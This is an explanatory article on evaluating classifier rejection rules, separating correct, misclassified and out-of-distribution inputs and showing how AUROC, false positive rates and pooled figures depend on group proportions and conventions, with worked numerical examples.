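# Separating misclassified in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution inputs when evaluating rejection rules

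## What should a rejection rule accept and what should it reject?

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It always gives an answer, because the list has no entry for "none of these" or "not sure". Where wrong answers can do serious harm, as in medical diagnosis or driving, engineers can add a rejection rule, which withholds some answers and sends those inputs to a person. The rule should withhold an answer when the classifier would misclassify an input from a listed class, or when the input belongs to no class on the list. Researchers have mostly studied these two cases separately, on different test data, and the usual measure of how well a rule detects inputs from unlisted classes doesn't account for whether the classifier labels inputs from listed classes correctly.

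*A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) uses the example of a classifier with two classes, lion and tiger. Suppose it correctly labels a clear photograph of a lion "lion", but gives a blurred tiger the same label. It also receives pictures of a leopard and a car, and any label it gives them is wrong because neither belongs to its two classes. A user would want the classifier's answer only for the clear lion.

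### Softmax, confidence score and threshold

A neural network classifier first computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $v_1, \dots, v_K$ into positive shares that add up to one:

$$\pi_i = \frac{\exp(v_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(v_k)}$$

With a logit of 4 for lion and 1 for tiger, the shares are about 0.95 and 0.05. The classifier's label is the class with the largest share, and that share is called the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. MSP is the simplest confidence score, which is a number assigned to each input that is higher when the prediction deserves more trust. Among the many other scores, the energy score uses the logits directly, and some measure how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal features. These scores are post-hoc, meaning that one computes them from a trained classifier without changing its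 predictions.

A confidence score becomes a rejection rule when someone sets a threshold $t$. The system outputs its prediction for an input $x$ if the score $S(x)$ is at least $t$, and abstains otherwise. Shin and Kim (2026) define selective classification this way in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, and describe maximum softmax probability (MSP) as still the canonical baseline for predicting a classifier's errors.

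An MSP of 0.95 should not be read as a 95% chance of being right. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average MSP of 91%, higher than the 86% average on real digits that the classifier got wrong. Part of the cause is the exponential in the formula, which turns a small rise in one logit into a large rise in its share. The other part is that the shares have to add up to one over the listed classes, so all of the leopard's probability must go to lion or tiger, and nothing guarantees an even split. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a cat-or-dog classifier that confidently mislabels an airplane because the airplane happens to have a feature that distinguishes cats from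 dogs.

A rejection rule can tolerate this to some extent because it needs only the order of the scores, and its threshold can be set at 0.97 as easily as at 0.5. The order is informative. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a correctly classified test image had a higher MSP than a misclassified one in about 93% of pairs.

Suppose the four pictures have MSPs of 0.98 for the clear lion, 0.62 for the blurred tiger, 0.71 for the leopard and 0.93 for the car. A threshold of 0.9 accepts both the lion and the car, while raising it to 0.95 accepts only the lion.

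### Three groups of test inputs

The clear lion is a correct in-distribution input because it comes from the same source of data as the training pictures and the classifier labels it correctly. The blurred tiger is a misclassified in-distribution input, provided that the training pictures included blurred ones. The leopard and the car are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which many papers call novel, because their true classes are not among those the classifier was trained on. A rejection rule should accept only correct in-distribution inputs.

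The list of classes alone determines whether an input is OOD, so a leopard is OOD for every lion-or-tiger classifier, however good. Whether an in-distribution input counts as correct or misclassified depends on the particular classifier, and a better one might label the blurred tiger "tiger". Kim and colleagues make the same point when they apply the word "unknown" to samples rather than classes, so that a picture of a tiger is unknown to a classifier that gets it wrong, although "tiger" is on the list. Retraining a classifier therefore moves pictures between the correct and misclassified groups, which means the rejection problem differs between two classifiers even when they are tested on the same images. Comparing post-hoc scores on one fixed classifier avoids this.

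Within the OOD group, researchers distinguish near-OOD inputs, such as the leopard, which resemble the training classes in meaning, from far-OOD inputs, such as the car, which do not. Kim and colleagues used existing class hierarchies to separate the two in their benchmarks, counting a novel class as near if it shared a parent category with a training class. In one hierarchy, for example, lion, tiger and leopard all fall under "large carnivores".

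This definition of OOD depends only on the input's class, so it excludes familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions. If a classifier has learned to recognise lions only from photographs, a pencil sketch of a lion is not OOD. A change of conditions that leaves the classes alone is called covariate shift, and the arrival of new classes is called semantic shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, follows the same convention, under which a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) treats semantic shift as the mainstream meaning of OOD but notes that some researchers want to reject covariate shift as well. It describes this as reasonable for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps answer only on inputs exactly like its training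 data.

### Three tasks

Researchers have defined three tasks on these groups. The table shows whether each of the four pictures should get a high or low score under each task.

| Picture | Group | Misclassification detection | OOD detection | SCOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lion, labelled "lion" | Correct in-distribution | High | High | High |
| Blurred tiger, labelled "lion" | Misclassified in-distribution | Low | High | Low |
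| Leopard | OOD (near) | Not tested | Low | Low |
| Car | OOD (far) | Not tested | Low | Low |

Misclassification detection, also called failure prediction, assumes that every test input comes from the training distribution, and the score has to separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection separates all in-distribution inputs from all OOD inputs. Selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data (SCOD) aims to accept in-distribution inputs that the model classifies correctly and reject both misclassified in-distribution inputs and OOD inputs.

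The tasks differ in the row for the blurred tiger. In OOD detection, the picture should get a high score even though the classifier gets it wrong. According to Zhang and colleagues, an ideal system should first tell whether an input's class is on the list and then, if it is, name the class accurately. OOD detection covers only the first step. "Tiger" is on the list, so the detector should accept the picture, and the wrong label counts against the classifier's accuracy, which is measured separately.

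Counting pairs with the invented scores shows the effect. OOD detection compares each in-distribution picture with each novel one, which makes four pairs. The lion, at 0.98, scores higher than both the leopard and the car, but the tiger, at 0.62, scores lower than both. Half of the pairs are therefore in the wrong order, which is no better than chance. Yet a threshold of 0.95 on the same score accepts the lion and rejects the other three pictures, as a user would want. SCOD compares the lion with each of those three and finds every pair in the right order. The blurred tiger's low score puts two pairs in the wrong order under OOD detection but one in the right order under SCOD.

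Suppose a second score gives the tiger 0.99 and leaves the other pictures' scores unchanged. OOD detection improves to four pairs out of four. But no threshold can now accept the lion without also accepting the tiger with its wrong label, so the rule is worse for anyone who relies on the answers. Xia and Bouganis (2022) make the general argument in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. A new score can improve OOD detection by moving novel inputs further below correctly classified ones, which also helps SCOD, or by moving misclassified inputs up towards the correctly classified ones, which harms SCOD.

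Under SCOD, a low score on an in-distribution input is acceptable only if the classifier mislabelled it. Had the classifier labelled the blurred tiger "tiger", still with an MSP of 0.62, rejecting it would be a loss under all three tasks. Whether the label is correct therefore matters when interpreting some criticism of MSP. Li and colleagues looked at photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with a thousand classes, that show several objects and so have more than one defensible label. Classifiers gave these images low confidence, and logit-based scores such as MSP barely separated them from novel images, with the multi-label image scoring higher in only about 60% of pairs. This is a failure at OOD detection, which Li and colleagues attribute to confusing uncertainty over which listed label applies with uncertainty over whether any does. Under SCOD, it is a failure only to the extent that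 the classifier labelled the multi-label images correctly, and comparing all of them with novel images does not show how many it did.

The right task depends on the purpose of the rejection. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) distinguish new-class detection, which helps people collect data on new categories and teach them to the model, from failure detection, which is meant to keep wrong answers out of use. Someone looking for new animals to add to the list has no interest in blurred tigers, so the OOD-detection grouping is correct for that person. They also point out that researchers have often justified OOD detection as a way to prevent failures while testing it on new classes. In the failure-detection papers they describe, "OOD" covers any image that the model gets wrong, including the tiger.

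### How the joint task came about

Hendrycks and Gimpel posed both older problems in a 2016 paper and proposed the same score, MSP, for both. They tested it on images, text and speech, but in separate experiments for each problem. One set compared right answers with wrong ones, and the other compared in-distribution inputs with inputs from elsewhere, such as photographs of scenes shown to a classifier of objects and animals. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, MSP did about equally well at both, putting 93% of pairs in the right order for errors and 95% for scenes.

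The paper is not quite consistent about which test examples belong on the in-distribution side of the second comparison. Its general description includes the correctly classified ones, while its account of the image experiments includes all of them. The choice can hardly matter for the CIFAR-10 classifier, which misclassified about 5% of its test images. It could matter for the classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, where about a fifth of the in-distribution images would be misclassified if all were included. Later work on OOD detection settled on including all test examples.

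After that, researchers mostly studied the two problems separately. In 2021, Kim and colleagues reviewed the benchmarks used in earlier papers and found that they covered only part of the range, typically errors on familiar data or novel inputs of one kind. They argued that the two problems were one, since a system that asks for human help when a score falls below some threshold must give low scores to both wrong answers and irrelevant inputs. They named the joint task unknown detection and built benchmarks with in-distribution, near-OOD and far-OOD images. They reported that methods designed for one of the older tasks often did poorly on the other.

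Xia and Bouganis adopted the task in 2022 and renamed it SCOD to stress that the objective is classification and that detecting OOD inputs is a means to it. They also changed the reporting to treat correctly classified in-distribution inputs as the positive class, and misclassified inputs and each set of OOD images as separate negative classes. This gave each score separate results for detecting errors and for detecting OOD inputs. Several well-known OOD detectors were worse than MSP at detecting errors.

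The joint view has spread slowly. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) also aim to accept correctly classified in-distribution samples and reject both misclassified and out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. They still describe most prior work as treating OOD detection and failure prediction as separate problems.

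## How are AUROC and the false positive rate computed for each pair of groups?

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) and the false positive rate (FPR) measure how well a confidence score separates any two of the three groups. AUROC is the share of pairs, with one input from each group, that the score puts in the right order, as in the counts with the lion and the tiger. FPR is the share of the unwanted group that scores above a fixed threshold.

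### The procedure

1. Run the trained classifier on the in-distribution test set and on each OOD test set.
2. Compare each in-distribution prediction with the true label, and put the input in the correct or the misclassified group. OOD inputs need no such check.
3. Compute the confidence score of every input.
4. Choose two groups, form every pair that takes one input from each, and count the pairs in which the input from the first group scores higher.

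For a group $P$ of $n_P$ inputs and a group $N$ of $n_N$ inputs, the pairwise AUROC is

$$A(P,N)=\frac{1}{n_P\,n_N}\sum_{x\in P}\sum_{y\in N} c(x,y),$$

where $c(x,y)$ is 1 if $S(x)>S(y)$, ½ if the two scores are equal and 0 otherwise. It estimates the probability that a random member of $P$ scores above a random member of $N$. The rule is much older than neural network classifiers. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, applied it to a reader's ratings of 109 brain scans, 51 of them abnormal, and found that an abnormal scan got the more suspicious rating in 89% of pairs. They also explained why this probability needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

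In practice, a program ranks the scores of both groups together, from lowest to highest, and adds up the ranks of group $P$. If that sum is $R_P$, the number of correctly ordered pairs is $R_P - n_P(n_P+1)/2$. This avoids comparing the pairs one by one. The ImageNet benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, for example, has 45,000 in-distribution test images and a near-OOD set of 49,000, which makes about 2.2 billion pairs.

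The calculation is the same for every pair of groups. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) gives AUROC formulas for misclassification detection and OOD detection that differ only in the label attached to each input.

Recall is the share of correctly classified inputs that the rule accepts. The false positive rate (FPR) at 95% recall uses the highest threshold that keeps recall at or above 95%. For misclassified inputs, the FPR is the share that score at or above this threshold, and the same calculation applies to each OOD set. Xia and Bouganis point out that an engineer can find such a threshold before deployment using only labelled in-distribution data.

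### Ten inputs by hand

Suppose a classifier gets five test inputs right, with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and two wrong, with scores of 0.75 and 0.50. Three OOD inputs score 0.65, 0.40 and 0.30.

Comparing each correct input with each misclassified input gives ten pairs. The correct inputs at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 score higher than both misclassified inputs, which makes six correctly ordered pairs. Those at 0.70 and 0.60 score higher than only the misclassified input at 0.50, which adds two more, so the AUROC is 8/10, or 80%. Comparing correct inputs with OOD inputs gives fifteen pairs. Only the correct input at 0.60 and the OOD input at 0.65 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 14/15, or 93%. Comparing misclassified inputs with OOD inputs gives six pairs. Only the misclassified input at 0.50 and the OOD input at 0.65 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. The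 rule should reject both of these groups, so a high value for this third AUROC is neither good nor bad.

Lowering the threshold one input at a time shows where the "area" in the name comes from.

| Threshold | Correct accepted | Misclassified accepted | OOD accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1/5 | 0/2 | 0/3 |
| 0.90 | 2/5 | 0/2 | 0/3 |
| 0.80 | 3/5 | 0/2 | 0/3 |
| 0.75 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 0/3 |
| 0.70 | 4/5 | 1/2 | 0/3 |
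| 0.65 | 4/5 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.60 | 5/5 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.50 | 5/5 | 2/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.40 | 5/5 | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| 0.30 | 5/5 | 2/2 | 3/3 |

Plotting the second column on the vertical axis against the third column on the horizontal axis gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for correct against misclassified inputs. Each of the two errors adds a strip under the curve that is half a unit wide and as high as the share of correct inputs that score above that error. The strip is 3/5 high for the error at 0.75 and 1 high for the error at 0.50. The area under the curve is ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 1 = 0.8, which matches the result from counting pairs.

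The false positive rates come from a single row. At 80% recall the threshold is 0.70, and the rule accepts half of the misclassified inputs and none of the OOD inputs. With only five correct inputs, recall changes in steps of 20 percentage points, so a recall of at least 95% requires accepting all five. This lowers the threshold to 0.60, where the rule also accepts one of the three OOD inputs.

### Reading the figures

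An AUROC of 100% means that every member of the first group scores above every member of the second. A score that ignores the input gives 50% on average. A very informative score can also give 50%, for example if half of the errors score above every correct input and the other half score below them all.

When AUROC is below 50%, the score usually puts the pairs in the wrong order. Xia and Bouganis tested a score called Residual, which drops when part of a network's internal features falls outside the directions typical of its training data. On a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes, Residual's AUROC for correct against misclassified inputs was 47.6%, so it was nearly useless for finding errors. For correct inputs against frames of colonoscopy video it was 38%, so the video frames got the higher score in 62% of pairs. Reversing the sign of the score would raise that AUROC to 62%, but it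 would also lower the AUROC for pictures of textures from 83% to 17%.

A score can have a good AUROC but a poor FPR. In the same experiment, MSP had an AUROC of 90.4% for correct against misclassified inputs, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the correct inputs also accepted 52% of the errors. AUROC averages over every threshold, whereas the FPR at 95% recall depends on where the lowest-scoring few per cent of the correct inputs lie. If 94% of the correct inputs score above every error and the other 6% score below every error, the AUROC is 94%, but the threshold has to fall below all of the errors to reach 95% recall, so the FPR is 100%.

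The FPR at 95% recall only loosely constrains the AUROC. An FPR of $f$ fixes a single point on the ROC curve, and since the curve never falls, the area under it must lie between $0.95(1-f)$ and $1-0.05f$. For example, an FPR of 52% allows any AUROC from about 46% to 97%.

AUROC and the FPR can therefore rank scores differently. Averaged over Xia and Bouganis's OOD sets, a score called ViM had a slightly higher AUROC than the energy score, 92.3% against 92.1%, but a worse FPR, 38% against 35%. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by reinforcement learning, compares the detector with the best AUROC to the one with the best FPR for each kind of anomaly. These are the same detector for the simpler anomalies but not for every kind, and *OOD-RL-Bench* recommends deciding on an operational priority before choosing a detector. For a rule that will run at one threshold, the FPR near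 that threshold is more relevant than AUROC.

### Conventions that change the number

Before comparing published figures, a reader has to check which group counts as positive in each paper. The choice hardly matters for AUROC, because someone who treats OOD inputs as positive normally also reverses the score, so that higher means more novel, and the two changes cancel out. Making only one of them turns an AUROC of 8/10 into 2/10, which is easy to notice.

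Unlike the AUROC, the FPR depends on which group is treated as positive. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat in-distribution inputs as positive, others treat OOD inputs as positive, and a few don't specify. With in-distribution inputs as positive, "FPR at 95%" is the share of OOD inputs that the rule accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. With OOD inputs as positive, it is the share of in-distribution inputs that the rule rejects when it rejects 95% of OOD inputs. In the ten-input example, if 95% again means all of a group, accepting every correct input also accepts one of the three OOD inputs (33%), while rejecting every OOD input also rejects one of the five correct inputs (20%). Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also simulated a detector whose FPR is 46%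 under one convention and 80% under the other.

Two papers from May 2026 still define false positives in opposite ways. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts OOD inputs mistaken for in-distribution ones, while *What Information Matters?* (2026) counts in-distribution inputs mistaken for OOD. The definition also changed between versions of the OpenOOD benchmark. The first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), describes in-distribution examples as positive, but Zhang and colleagues made OOD samples positive in version 1.5.

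Knowing which group a paper calls positive isn't enough to interpret its FPR, because the paper can set the threshold on the other group. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, treats OOD samples as positive but measures FPR at the threshold where 95% of the in-distribution data is correctly classified as in-distribution. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) also treats OOD samples as positive, and reports the share of them detected at a false positive rate of 5%. Rejecting 5% of in-distribution inputs is the same as accepting 95% of them, so subtracting the share of OOD samples detected from 100% gives the FPR with in-distribution inputs as positive. It is therefore safest to describe an FPR by naming both the group used to set the threshold and the group in which errors are counted.

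A rejection rule's threshold should be based on the correctly classified inputs. Most OOD-detection papers base it on all in-distribution inputs, including errors, which tend to score low and pull the threshold down. In the ten-input example, accepting at least 80% of all seven in-distribution inputs lowers the threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 and raises the share of OOD inputs accepted from none to a third. Using only the correct inputs also gives every unwanted group the same threshold, so the FPR for errors and the FPR for each OOD set describe the same rule.

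### Sampling error

AUROC and the false positive rate would be somewhat different on another test sample. The size of this sampling error depends on the number of inputs in both groups, and the misclassified group shrinks as the classifier improves. With 10,000 in-distribution test images, a classifier with 97% accuracy classifies 9,700 correctly and misclassifies only 300, while the OOD group might contain 10,000 images.

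Nicholls (2014), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling*, explains the two sources of error for an AUROC that measures how well a program ranks active molecules above inactive ones. Carried over to correct and misclassified inputs, his account runs as follows. For each misclassified input, take the share of correct inputs that score above it. The average of those shares is the AUROC. Their variance, divided by the number of misclassified inputs, is one part of the squared standard error. The other part comes from the correct inputs in the same way:

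$$\mathrm{Var}(A)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_C)}{n_C}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_M)}{n_M}.$$

Here $p_C$ is the share of errors that a correct input ranks above, and $p_M$ is the share of correct inputs that rank above an error. The second term usually dominates because its denominator is 300, while the first term's is 9,700. Collecting more correct inputs or more OOD images does not reduce that second term.

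The formula needs the individual scores. A reader who has only a published AUROC and the group sizes can assume a typical shape for the ROC curve, as Hanley and McNeil did, and use

$$\mathrm{Var}(A)\approx\frac{A^2(1-A)/(1+A)}{n_C}+\frac{A(1-A)^2/(2-A)}{n_M}.$$

The assumed shape is asymmetric, so swapping the two groups changes the confidence interval. For an AUROC of 90% and 300 errors, the 95% interval is ±1.1 points in one order and ±2.3 points in the other. For 10,000 OOD images, it is ±0.4 points in either order. When the raw scores are available, the first formula is better because it avoids this ambiguity.

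The FPR is less precise. For a fixed threshold, the FPR is a proportion $p$ of $n$ inputs, with a 95% interval of about $\pm1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. But the threshold is also estimated from a sample. With 9,700 correct inputs, the recall at a given threshold has a standard error of about 0.22 points. On the assumed curve with an AUROC of 90%, the FPR rises by roughly six points for each further point of recall near 95%. At that slope, the uncertainty in the threshold adds a standard error of 1.3 points to the FPR.

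| Figure | 300 misclassified inputs | 10,000 OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of 90% | ±1.1 to ±2.3 points | ±0.4 points |
| FPR of 50%, threshold taken as given | ±5.7 points | ±1.0 point |
| FPR of 50%, allowing for the uncertain threshold | ±6.2 points | ±2.8 points |

So a three-point difference in FPR between two scores may mean little for errors, even if the same difference would be worth noticing on a large OOD set. The uncertainty is much greater for very small groups. *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors* reports a detection rate of 91.7% on twelve malignant test cases, with an exact interval of 61.5% to 99.8%.

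Comparing two scores computed on the same inputs requires a separate calculation, because a sample that happens to contain easy images raises both AUROCs. The variance of the difference between the AUROCs is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, the form used in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*. When the AUROCs rise and fall together across samples, the interval for the difference can be much narrower than the separate intervals suggest.

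### Repeated training runs

These intervals all describe a single trained classifier. Training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order, so a second run on the same data gives different scores and partly different errors. Testing that one classifier on more data cannot measure this variation.

Kim and colleagues trained each classifier five times. For MSP on their small-image benchmark, the AUROC for near-OOD images averaged 72.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across the runs. The average for random-noise images was almost the same, 72.1%, but the standard deviation was 14 points for the AUROC and 21 points for the FPR. The test used 4,000 familiar images and 10,000 noise images, for which the formula above gives a sampling standard error of about half a point, so almost all the variation in the noise result came from training. A likely reason is that noise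 images look much alike to a network, so it gives them all similar confidence, and whether that confidence is high or low depends partly on chance.

Xia and Bouganis also averaged over five runs, and Zhang and colleagues went from one run per method to three, except on full-size ImageNet, where training takes a lot of computation. An average alone would have hidden what happened with the noise images, so the spread across runs should be reported with it. It is also best to compute each run's figures from that run's own errors and then average them, rather than pool scores from different classifiers.

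### What the order of scores leaves out

Hendrycks and Gimpel, who brought AUROC to both detection problems, considered it an advantage that AUROC "sidesteps the issue of threshold selection". Humblot-Renaux and colleagues consider this a defect, because a deployed system needs a threshold. They simulated three sets of three detectors, with the same AUROC within each set. In the first set, all three had an AUROC of 100%, but one left a wide gap between the in-distribution and OOD scores, while another left so little that a slightly misplaced threshold would have ruined its performance. Neither AUROC nor the FPR, which was zero for all three, reflected this difference.

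They also propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), for scores between 0 and 1 where higher means more likely OOD. AUTC is the average of the areas under two curves, which show the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged and the share of OOD inputs missed at each threshold. Lower is better. AUTC is 0 if every familiar input scores 0 and every OOD input scores 1, and 0.5 for a random detector. The two perfect detectors had AUTCs of 5% and 43%.

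AUTC is simpler than its definition makes it look. The area under the first curve equals the average score of the familiar inputs, and the area under the second equals one minus the average score of the OOD inputs. Hence

$$\mathrm{AUTC}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\bar S_{\text{familiar}}-\bar S_{\text{OOD}}\right),$$

and the measure depends only on the distance between two averages. That makes it sensitive to the units of the score, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. Take the ten inputs again and replace every score $s$ with $0.9+s/10$. A threshold of 0.97 now accepts exactly the inputs that 0.70 accepted before, and every AUROC and FPR stays the same. For correct against OOD inputs, however, AUTC worsens from 0.33 to 0.48 (with the two roles swapped, since here a high score means trust). A gap that is narrow on paper is dangerous only if the scores of new inputs shift by a comparable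 amount, and AUTC contains no information about that.

A detector can also have the better AUTC and still accept more OOD images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared two detectors, ODIN and SNGP, on classifiers of CIFAR-10, with Tiny ImageNet (small photographs from 200 classes) as one of the OOD sets. SNGP had the better, lower AUTC, 26% against ODIN's 34%. But when each threshold accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, SNGP accepted 14% of the Tiny ImageNet images and ODIN 4%. They leave open whether wider separation leads to more robust detection.

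Their point about thresholds is stronger than the measure they built on it. Many evaluations choose a new threshold for each OOD set, which no deployed system can do. When ODIN's threshold was tuned on photographs of house numbers, it wrongly accepted 18.5% of them and wrongly rejected 18.5% of the CIFAR-10 images. With the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, ODIN accepted 51% of the house numbers. A third threshold, chosen to balance the two error rates on a separate set of novel images, accepted only 17% of the house numbers but rejected nearly 20% of the CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC for house numbers was 90% with all three thresholds.

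Reporting the FPR at 95% recall of correct inputs partly fixes this problem. The threshold is the same for every unwanted group and requires no OOD data, and results like the 51% become visible. However, this FPR is only one point on the curve, and the choice of 95% is just a convention. A hospital that can send a fifth of its cases to a doctor would want the FPR at 80% recall. An FPR measured with a threshold taken from the test set also doesn't show whether that threshold will still accept 95% of the correct inputs on new data. An evaluator can check this by fixing the threshold on separate validation data, applying it unchanged to the test set, and reporting the recall there and the share of each unwanted group that it accepts.

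## What does a single pooled figure hide?

An evaluator can reduce the three groups to a single AUROC in two ways. Pooled-reject AUROC measures how well a score separates correctly classified in-distribution inputs from misclassified and OOD inputs, which is the division a rejection rule has to make. Pooled in-distribution AUROC, the usual OOD-detection figure, measures how well it separates all in-distribution inputs, correct or misclassified, from OOD inputs. Each is a weighted average of two pairwise AUROCs, and the weights depend on the proportions of the groups in the test set. Adding test images from one group can therefore change which of two scores has the higher pooled AUROC.

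### Misclassified and OOD inputs on one side

Suppose a test set has $n_C$ correct, $n_M$ misclassified and $n_O$ OOD inputs. Pooled-reject AUROC is the share of correctly ordered pairs among all pairs of one correct input and one input that the rule should reject. There are $n_C(n_M+n_O)$ such pairs. In $n_C n_M$ of them the other input is misclassified, and the score orders a share $\mathrm{AUROC}(C,M)$ of these correctly. In the remaining $n_C n_O$ the other input is OOD, and the share is $\mathrm{AUROC}(C,O)$. Adding the correctly ordered pairs and dividing by the total gives

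$$\mathrm{AUROC}(C,\,M\cup O)=w\,\mathrm{AUROC}(C,M)+(1-w)\,\mathrm{AUROC}(C,O),\qquad w=\frac{n_M}{n_M+n_O}.$$

The number of correct inputs cancels, so the weight $w$ is the misclassified share of everything the rule should reject. In the ten-input example, 8 of the 10 pairs of a correct and a misclassified input were in the right order, as were 14 of the 15 pairs of a correct and an OOD input. That makes 22 of 25 pairs, or 0.88. The formula gives the same result with $w=2/5$, since 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.933 = 0.88.

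Xia and Bouganis mention this weighted average but report its two components separately. The same arithmetic applies outside rejection rules. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of biased labels in medical data, splits an AUROC by patient group. Both positive and negative cases divide into groups, so the sum has four terms, two of which compare patients across groups. Merging test images from two hospitals also produces cross terms, which compare correctly classified inputs from one hospital with errors and novel images from the other. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) warns that such cross-group pairs can lower the overall figure even when the score ranks inputs well within every group.

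The classifier and the in-distribution test set determine the number of errors, but the experimenter chooses how many OOD images to collect, and so chooses $w$. Suppose two hypothetical detectors run on a classifier that gets 80% of 10,000 in-distribution images right, which leaves 2,000 errors. Detector A has an AUROC of 0.90 both for separating correct inputs from misclassified ones and for separating correct inputs from OOD ones. Detector B is worse at detecting errors, at 0.70, but better at detecting OOD inputs, at 0.95.

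| OOD images collected | $w$ | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.925 |
| 8,000 | 0.2 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.825 |

B does better on the pooled figure with 18,000 novel images and worse with 2,000, although neither detector has changed. The two detectors tie when B's lead on novel inputs, weighted by $1-w$, equals its deficit on errors, weighted by $w$. With a lead of 0.05 and a deficit of 0.20, they tie at $w=0.05/(0.05+0.20)=0.2$.

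Existing test sets fall on both sides of this point. The ImageNet benchmark of Zhang and colleagues has 45,000 in-distribution test images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports an accuracy of about 76% for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with its original training, so it would make roughly 10,700 errors on these images. The benchmark's two near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images, and NINCO, with 5,879. Pooling the errors with SSB-hard gives $w=0.18$, and pooling them with NINCO gives $w=0.65$. If A and B each kept the same pairwise AUROCs across the two sets, B would score slightly higher than A on SSB-hard (0.905 to 0.900) and much lower on NINCO (0.789 to 0.900). Both sets are still in use, and *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) lists them among its test data.

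Misclassified inputs can have very little effect on the pooled figure. The small-image benchmark of Kim and colleagues has 4,000 in-distribution test images, of which the baseline classifier gets about 1,000 wrong, and 29,640 OOD images in five sets. If all the misclassified and OOD images were pooled, $w$, the misclassified share, would be about 0.03. A ten-point improvement in the AUROC for separating correct from misclassified inputs would then raise the pooled-reject AUROC by only 0.3 points.

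*Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning* (2021) uses equally many in-distribution and OOD images. Misclassified inputs then have weight $w=(1-a)/(2-a)$ for a classifier with accuracy $a$, which is 0.17 at 80% accuracy and 0.05 at 95%. It is reasonable for errors to count less when there are fewer of them, but equal numbers also imply that half of the inputs in use will be novel, and few deployed systems would receive a share close to that.

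If a share $\pi$ of the inputs in use are OOD, the weight that describes the system is

$$w=\frac{(1-\pi)(1-a)}{(1-\pi)(1-a)+\pi}.$$

Suppose a hospital's classifier is 95% accurate on familiar cases and one case in a hundred is novel. Errors then make up 83% of what the rule should reject. On a test set with equal numbers of familiar and novel cases, B beats A by 0.938 to 0.900, but with the hospital's proportions B loses by 0.742 to 0.900. Xia and Bouganis point out that practitioners cannot control the share of OOD inputs and will probably know little about it. That is a good reason to publish the two pairwise AUROCs, which cannot be recovered from the pooled figure alone but let a reader compute it for any $w$.

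### Correct and misclassified inputs on one side

The same counting works for pooled in-distribution AUROC. Now the number of OOD inputs cancels, and the weight is the accuracy $a=n_C/(n_C+n_M)$:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(C\cup M,\,O)=a\,\mathrm{AUROC}(C,O)+(1-a)\,\mathrm{AUROC}(M,O).$$

In the ten-input example, accuracy is 5/7. Correct inputs outscored OOD inputs in 14 of 15 pairs, and misclassified inputs outscored OOD inputs in 5 of 6. The pooled figure is therefore 19 of 21 pairs, or 0.905. The formula gives the same value, since 5/7 × 14/15 + 2/7 × 5/6 = 19/21.

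In an appendix, Yang and colleagues derive this identity from the law of total probability. They also publish both pooled figures and all three pairwise AUROCs for three scores on ImageNet. With an accuracy of about 77% and a $w$ of about 0.25, the two identities reproduce all six pooled figures to within about 0.3 points.

Pooled in-distribution AUROC has one advantage over pooled-reject AUROC, because collecting more OOD images of the same kind makes it more precise without changing what it measures. But it has two serious faults as a measure of a rejection rule. It omits $\mathrm{AUROC}(C,M)$, which measures how well the score finds wrong answers. It also includes $\mathrm{AUROC}(M,O)$ with a positive sign, so ranking misclassified inputs above novel ones raises the pooled figure, even though the rule should reject both.

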